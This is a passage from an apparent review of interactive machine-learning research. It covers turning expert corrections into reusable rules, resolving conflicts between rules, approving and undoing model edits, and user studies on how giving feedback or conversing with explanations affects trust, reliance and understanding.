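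The therapist's edit was implicitly limited to one patient. RuleEdit keeps that limit by default, because a rule applies only to the patient it was written for, but pooling applies the rule to every other patient too. The embedding preview may have made this worse by helping people fit their edits more closely to one patient, which would explain why the study condition with the largest individual gains had the worst pooled results.

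Label errors could also have contributed to the loss from retraining, since participants' unaided grades were right only about 68% of the time. When participants labeled the same case differently, the researchers used the majority label, which would still be wrong if most of them had made the same mistake. The researchers suggest updating the two assessments separately, selecting feedback more strictly and limiting how much the model can change in response to new data. They did all of this testing offline, so no clinic has yet used the edited system.

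### Corrections that become reusable rules

Another system shares corrections deliberately. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) presents FD-SCoPE, which answers questions about a table of 159 records of cancer drug trials. Many questions concern something the table implies but doesn't record, such as the protein targeted by a drug that the table may list only by name. FD-SCoPE first selects the relevant trials with a database query. It then works out the missing value for each trial, either with a short program or by having a language model read the rows.

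When an expert corrects some of these values, the system tries to turn the corrections into a rule:

1. It groups the corrections by family of question, such as dosing schedules, and by the column that contains the evidence.
2. If there are at least six different values, it sets aside 30% of them.
3. A language model writes a program to reproduce the remaining corrections, along with a one-sentence summary that a clinician can check.
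4. The system accepts the program if it agrees with at least 90% of the values it was written from and at least 90% of those set aside. The language model gets up to four attempts.

Some families are simply lists of facts, such as which drug belongs to which class, and can't be tested on the values set aside. For these families, the system fits the program to every correction and requires 95% agreement.

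Roy Choudhury and colleagues tested this on 1,500 questions in 31 families, using 299 for feedback and holding out the other 1,201. They simulated the corrections by supplying the reference answers, so the feedback had none of the mistakes a real expert might make. No clinician used the system. The system learned 24 programs, and F1 for the missing values on the held-out questions rose from 77.9% to 84.9%.

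When the researchers took corrections from only half of the trials, accuracy on the other half rose from 84.1% to 90.5%, so the system had learned more than the individual answers. The gains were concentrated in a few families. F1 on dosing schedules rose from 21.0% to 93.1%, while 20 of the 31 families changed by less than one point.

F1 on one family of held-out questions fell from 100% to 5.9% after the feedback, because the system applied a rule it had learned for a neighbouring family. The questions were about anti-VEGF drugs, which block the growth of blood vessels that feed a tumour. Because the family made up only 17 of the 1,201 questions, the drop took about 1.3 points off the overall average, which still rose by seven points.

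In both the stroke and cancer systems, a rule affects more cases than the one that prompted it. As a result, 24 programs improved the answers to 176 questions nobody had corrected. For the same reason, edits that suited one patient did harm when pooled, and a rule for one family of questions ruined the answers to another.

The acceptance test in step 4 could not have caught the anti-VEGF failure, because it checks a program only against corrections from the program's own family. The borrowed rule may have been accurate in its original family, but it needed a test in the family where the system was about to use it. The feedback questions included about a fifth of each family, so probably around four covered anti-VEGF drugs, with reference answers. Running the borrowed rule on those four would very likely have exposed the problem.

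The pathology system PEIRS used a method that includes such a check. The method stores the case that prompted each correction, and a new rule must not undo the answers to those stored cases. The check takes little work because the cases accumulate as people use the system, but it protects only the kinds of case that someone has already corrected.

### Conflicts between rules

According to Alkan and colleagues, two feedback rules conflict if a case could meet the conditions of both and the rules require different outcomes, even if no such case exists in the data. Suppose one officer's rule approves anyone with ten years in the same job, and another's refuses anyone who has missed two payments. If the bank has never had an applicant who fits both descriptions, a preview based on past applicants would show no problem, so the system has to compare the conditions themselves.

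Alkan and colleagues allow three repairs, but only asking the officers to agree gives the bank a policy on such applicants. Removing such applicants from both rules leaves the decision to the model and its training data, and blending the two outcomes only lets training continue.

Conflicts become more likely as rules accumulate. A set of 40 rules contains 780 pairs that could conflict. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) found that when software developers corrected their rules for AI coding tools, they added a new rule instead of editing an old one in 68.75% of cases. The study recommends tools that detect conflicts and use records of past sessions to find rules that are outdated or never used. It also found that rules about a program's overall architecture raised compliance by only 3.33%, so it is worth checking that a new rule for a language model has any effect.

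Comparing conditions can't settle some disagreements. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a slightly lower score than those with a little more. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since such applicants may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the score anyway, one because they thought a model should not penalize people for having no debt. Another was uncomfortable with the change and wanted to ask finance experts first. They largely agreed about the facts but disagreed about how the model should use them.

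### Who approves a change

GAM Changer makes users examine and confirm every edit before saving the model. This catches slips, but the person who confirms the edit may be the one who made it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards can't stop someone from introducing a harmful bias or manipulating the predictions on purpose. One data scientist worried that anyone could add whatever relationship they liked. Another worked at a company where a legal compliance team already inspected models and decided which features to keep.

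Roy Choudhury and colleagues consider an expert's approval of each learned rule a required step, but they skipped it in their experiment. They stored programs that passed the automatic test and marked them as approved. An expert might have caught the anti-VEGF error, but probably not by reading the rule alone, because the rule could have looked correct for the family it came from. The expert would also have needed to see which other questions the system would use the rule for.

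A rule for one patient can reasonably need less approval than a rule for all patients. A therapist who adjusts a threshold for one patient knows that patient and will soon notice a bad result. If the clinic wants to apply the threshold to all its patients, someone who knows the other patients should review it. Lee and Teo studied people working individually and left review by teams to future work.

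### Undoing a change

GAM Changer saves every edit as a separate version of the model, with a timestamp and a message where the user can explain the edit. Users can compare versions, return to an earlier one or discard a change. One data scientist said the history would help with the documentation that auditors require.

How easily a rule can be undone depends on how it was applied. With an overlay, someone can delete the rule and leave the rest in place. Retraining mixes the rule's effects with everything else the model learned, so the only reliable way to undo it is to restore a saved copy of the old model, which also lacks any good corrections made since. Deleting one rule can also change the effect of another. If a colleague had responded to the loan officer's clause by adding a rule that refuses anyone with a missed payment, that rule would remain after the clause was deleted and might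 refuse people whom the network would have approved.

Restoring an old version of the model affects only later decisions. If the bank had already lent money to the eight applicants, it would still have to find them, so the system needs to record which version and which rule produced each decision.

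## What the exchange does to the user

An exchange can change the person who takes part in it as well as the model. Researchers have measured four effects on users that are easy to confuse:

- Trust is how willing people say they are to depend on the model.
- Perceived accuracy is how often people think the model is right.
- Reliance is how often people follow the model.
- Understanding is how well people can predict what the model will do, which may differ from how well they feel they understand it.

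According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), after people receive feedback about an AI system, their stated beliefs may not change, may change too little, or may change without affecting how much they rely on the system. The paper treats the last case as a distinct kind of failure. For example, a loan officer who has just corrected several of a model's bad rules might think less of the model but still approve everyone it approves because the queue is long. More evidence may not help in this case, and the system may need to show more clearly how the officer's new belief bears on the decision.

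### Two studies that point in opposite directions

In a 2020 study by Honeycutt and colleagues, 153 people reviewed images in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had made the results by hand to control the errors. Some participants only judged whether each result was correct. Others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and the researchers told them the system would learn from this. Over three rounds, the system's accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same, regardless of what participants did.

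People who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate, even when it was improving. The effects were fairly small, with giving feedback accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust and 3.5% in perceived accuracy.

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues found in *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020) that feedback could also raise trust. They asked people to imagine using a simple classifier to sort their boss's emails into hockey and baseball. In one experiment, with 178 participants, the classifier was trained on 16 emails and was right 76.5% of the time. In the other, with 180 participants, it was trained on 200 emails and was right 94.4% of the time.

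Each participant reviewed 20 emails. Half the participants saw the three words that had most influenced each classification, and half saw no explanation. Within each half, a third gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the labels, and a third named three words that the model should use. The researchers said they would apply the feedback after the 20 emails, but they collected all the ratings without showing anyone an updated model.

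| Weaker model | No feedback | Correcting labels | Naming words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Would be frustrated using it, without explanations | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| The same, with explanations | 73% | 62% | 48% |
| Expected it to fix an earlier mistake, without explanations | 63% | 80% | 90% |
| The same, with explanations | 43% | 86% | 73% |

With the weaker model, both kinds of feedback raised trust, while explanations lowered it, apparently because they revealed the model's poor choice of words. Feedback accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust, by a rough calculation from the published statistics. That is about the same size as the effect in the face study, but in the opposite direction. Yet people who named words had a lower estimate of the model's accuracy than people who gave no feedback.

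With the stronger model, feedback had no clear overall effect on trust. But people who had to name words without seeing the model's own words trusted the model less than people who neither gave feedback nor saw an explanation.

People in every condition wanted to be able to give feedback. On average, they rated its importance 6.4 out of 7 for the weaker model and 6.3 for the stronger one. Smith-Renner and colleagues point out that these ratings do not show how often people would give feedback in practice.

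Trust and perceived accuracy may have moved in opposite directions because the questions were about different times. The accuracy question was whether the model could tell hockey from baseball, and the trust question was whether participants would trust it with their boss's emails. About 76% of those who had named words expected the model to do better on new emails, against 47% of those who had given no feedback. Those who had named words may have been expressing trust in an improved model they had not yet seen.

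### Correcting facts and correcting judgments

To reconcile such findings, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan suggest in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (July 2026) that feedback lowers trust when users correct objective errors, such as a face-detection box with no face in it, but not when they express a judgment, such as which words best indicate a text's subject.

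The first of their three experiments reused data from two groups in the 2020 face study and added two new groups, to separate the effect of making corrections from that of believing the system would learn. In the other two experiments, a classifier sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks and listed the five words that had most influenced its decision. Some participants gave no feedback, others corrected the labels, and others corrected the labels and edited the list of words. The systems in all three experiments were right 80% of the time in every round, and none of them learned from the feedback.

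| | Faces | Texts in a fixed order | Texts in varied orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 | 144 | 94 |
| Effect of more detailed feedback on trust | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Effect on perceived accuracy | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Perceived accuracy from first round to last | Fell | Rose | Rose |

In the face experiment, feedback had no significant effect on trust and a borderline significant effect on perceived accuracy, so the results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that feedback lowered both. People who made corrections did think the system had gotten worse, an effect that accounted for about 4% of the variation.

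The contrast between objective and subjective feedback is therefore weaker than the abstract suggests. The tasks differed in more than subjectivity, since the text experiments gave people an explanation, whereas a box around a face is part of the prediction itself. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity directly.

The email study is also hard to fit into this account. Correcting a hockey label is as objective as correcting a box, yet it raised trust in the weaker model. Choosing important words lowered perceived accuracy, even though the task is as subjective as it was in the textbook experiments. Subjectivity may matter, but it does not explain the conflicting results.

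The more robust finding is that people's impressions drifted while the system stayed the same. In the first text experiment, which round people were in accounted for about 17% of the variation in perceived accuracy. A company that surveyed users before and after adding a feedback feature could mistake this drift for an effect of the feature, so it would need a comparison group.

### Why correcting errors might lower trust

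Honeycutt and colleagues attributed their 2020 result to salience, meaning that people who spend time correcting errors remember them better and so overestimate how common they are. Suppose a system is right on 24 of 30 images. A user spends three seconds on each image the system got right and 30 seconds redrawing the boxes on each of the other six. The errors affect 20% of the images but take up more than 70% of the user's time.

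Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Naming words lowered the perceived accuracy of the weaker email model, which got five of the 20 emails wrong, but not of the stronger one, which got two wrong. An earlier study, *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018), found that showing people how an algorithm treated individual words could reassure those who had thought it inaccurate. It could also reduce the confidence of people who already had a theory of how the algorithm worked, because they saw errors that contradicted their theory.

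But editing lists of words should also have drawn attention to errors, and it had no significant effect in the textbook experiments. Correcting labels didn't reduce trust in the email study either. Participants in all of these studies judged whether the outputs were correct, even if they gave the model no feedback. Looking for errors therefore can't explain the differences between groups, but the time spent repairing them might. A direct test would ask people afterwards how many errors they remembered and compare their answers with their ratings of the system.

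### Feedback with no visible effect

People may also lose trust because they expect their feedback to matter and then see no result. This is plausible given research on human teams, which finds that people trust a leader more if the leader considers their input, and less if the leader asks for it and then ignores it.

The 2026 face experiment tested part of this explanation. The researchers told some participants that the system would learn from their responses between rounds, and others that the responses were only for quality control. The system never changed, so if disappointment lowered people's opinion of it, the first group should have been more critical. But telling participants that the system would learn had no significant effect on any measure. The 2020 result also suggests that disappointment isn't the full explanation, because trust was lower even when accuracy improved.

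However, participants could not easily tell whether the system was ignoring their feedback. Each round contained new images, and a system can learn from a correction and still make other mistakes. Those who expected the system to learn gave an average rating of 4.71 out of 7 to the statement that it used their feedback correctly. The experiment therefore shows little about people who can see that a system has ignored their feedback.

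In *Designing for the Human in the Loop*, Renner had participants adjust topic models, which group documents by theme. The models differed in how they used this input. Participants disliked slow updates most, followed by models that did not do what they had asked. They disagreed about unexpected changes elsewhere in the model, because some liked changes that brought up interesting information.

Seeing the effects of their actions can also improve people's experience. *The Impact of More Transparent Interfaces on Behavior in Personalized Recommendation* (Schnabel, Amershi and colleagues, 2020) describes an interface that let people preview how their actions would affect recommendations and highlighted what had changed. People preferred this design, found it more transparent and became more selective about which items they liked. These findings don't show whether people trust a system when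 they should.

Users' disappointment when their feedback has no effect may matter more with rules than with boxes around faces. A loan officer who deletes a condition and sees it again on the next application knows immediately that the system didn't apply the edit. But participants in Guo and colleagues' tic-tac-toe study were more satisfied when they could edit rules, even though the model never updated its predictions.

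The prospect of adjusting a model's predictions can also affect whether people choose to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals and offered most of them a model with an average error of about 80 bikes. Of those who had to accept its predictions unchanged, 51.1% chose to use it, compared with 73.9% of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes. Showing people curves of how each feature affected the prediction made no significant difference.

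People made this choice once, before their first prediction, so it reflects the appeal of having control rather than their experience of using it. Their adjustments also changed only individual predictions, not the model itself.

### What people learn by asking questions

Dialogue can improve understanding even if the user can't correct the model. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) tested this with a random forest that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. One group received all the explanations in a written report. The other got them by clicking on questions, such as which attributes mattered most, what would happen if one attribute changed, and which conditions would keep the prediction the same. The system answered the last of these with an Anchors rule.

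Participants then predicted the model's output without help, a test of forward simulation. People who had asked questions did significantly better. A randomly chosen person from that group would outscore a randomly chosen person from the other group about 65% of the time. But they did not feel they understood the model any better than the other group did. The researchers recruited 200 people and analyzed 107 after removing those who did not finish or seemed inattentive, so the result applies to fairly engaged users.

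The people who improved most usually asked about the most important attributes first and then asked what would happen if individual attributes changed. They used this "what if" question more than any other but rated it the least useful, so a designer who relied on ratings might remove it. The comparison does not prove that the question caused the learning, because more motivated people may have asked more.

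*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) tested whether conversation helps people pick the most accurate model. Its 120 participants saw three image classifiers that gave the same labels to five images but ranged in accuracy on others from 56.5% to 84.1%. They could identify the best classifier only from highlighted regions showing what each had relied on. Half of the participants then discussed an explanation with a human expert they believed was an AI system, while the other half spent 15 minutes reading.

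| Share of correct choices | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| LIME explanations, conversation | 38% | 53% |
| LIME explanations, reading | 37% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM explanations, conversation | 82% | 92% |
| Grad-CAM explanations, reading | 81% | 79% |

LIME and Grad-CAM are methods of finding the regions that influenced a classifier. Conversation helped with both, but the choice of method made more difference.

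Conversation also raised trust in the explanation methods by almost 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. This increase was appropriate because the researchers had chosen images where the better classifiers had more sensible explanations. An equally persuasive conversation about an unfaithful explanation could raise trust just as much and lead people to choose the wrong model.

### Trust in a model that is wrong

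*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) shows what can happen when an explanation makes a model more persuasive. In the study, 306 people each assessed ten loan applications. For each one, they first decided alone, and then they could change their answer after seeing the prediction of a model that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the predictions. The other groups could also explore explanations through a dashboard or one of three kinds of conversation.

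| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Guided conversation | Guided conversation about the user's reasons | Language model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Switched when they were wrong and the model was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the model was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Average minutes for the whole session | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

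People with explanations tended to accept more of the loan model's good advice, but they also accepted more of its bad advice. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who used the language model over-relied on the advice the most and were worst at identifying which features mattered to the loan model's predictions. A newer language model than GPT-4, which the study used, might explain the predictions better. But He and colleagues suspect that fluent explanations give people an illusion of understanding, in which case a more fluent model could make the problem worse.

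The fourth group's conversation came closest to a two-way exchange of explanations. Participants named the three features that had mattered most to them, and the system showed how these compared with the model's reasons. Their trust and reliance did not differ significantly from those of participants who had the ordinary guided conversation. Comparing reasons was not enough to make people notice when the model was wrong.

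Whether extra reliance helps depends on who is more likely to be right. Suppose a loan officer and a model disagree about 100 applicants, and the officer is right about 60 of them. About 48 final decisions would be correct if the officer behaved like the group that saw only predictions, compared with about 26 if the officer behaved like the language model group. If the officer were right about only 20 applicants, those totals would be 39 and 41, so the extra reliance would do no harm.

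Higher trust is a poor goal for a system that accepts corrections. A better goal is for users to accept fewer wrong predictions and reject fewer right ones, as they did with the rule-based warnings in Lee and Teo's stroke study. A fall in trust can be an improvement if people had overestimated the model, so researchers should compare perceived accuracy with actual accuracy before they treat the fall as a harm.

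### Which studies used rules

Most of the evidence on trust comes from explanations other than rules.

| Study | What people saw | What they could change or ask |
|---|---|---|
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2020, and the 2026 face experiment | Boxes around faces | The boxes |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2026 text experiments | Five influential words | The label and the words |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues | Three influential words, or nothing | The label, or the words to use |
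| Bohlen and colleagues | A curve for each feature, or nothing | The predicted number |
| Zhang and colleagues | Highlighted parts of an image | Any question |
| Mindlin and colleagues | Several kinds of explanation, including Anchors rules | A choice of set questions |
| He and colleagues | Several kinds of explanation, including paths through a decision tree | Set questions, or any question to the language model |

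In the last two studies, rules were only one of several kinds of explanation, so the results can't show what the rules contributed. The studies in which people edited rules provide evidence on outcomes other than trust: satisfaction in Guo and colleagues' study, users' predictions of the model in Chen and colleagues', and reliance in Lee and Teo's. Whether editing a rule raises or lowers trust remains uncertain.

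Feedback about words is probably the closest substitute, since it also concerns the model's reasons. But writing a rule takes more thought than naming words, and a rule's effects can be easier to check. These differences could raise or lower users' trust.

### Time and effort

People who talked to the language model in the loan study spent 40 minutes longer than those who saw only predictions, and were no more accurate. That is about four extra minutes per application, though the session times also include instructions and questionnaires. The conversations in Zhang and colleagues' study lasted about 15 minutes on average, and many of the questions were about machine learning basics or how the explanation method worked. A system could answer those once, during user training, instead of in every exchange.

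Feedback also helps a stronger model less. After the email study, Smith-Renner and colleagues applied each participant's feedback on the 20 emails to the models. On average, corrected labels raised the weaker model's accuracy from 76.5% to 83.6%, and the words participants named raised it to 86.2%. The stronger model rose from 94.4% to 95.1% with labels and 95.8% with words. Over 1,000 emails, one participant's words would prevent about 97 errors by the weaker model but only 14 by the stronger one.

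Seeing the model's explanations barely changed how much this feedback improved accuracy. Explanations may still have been worth showing to people who named words for the stronger model, because being asked for that much detail without an explanation had reduced their trust. If a model is already accurate, a designer could have it ask for detailed feedback less often and show its explanation whenever it asks.
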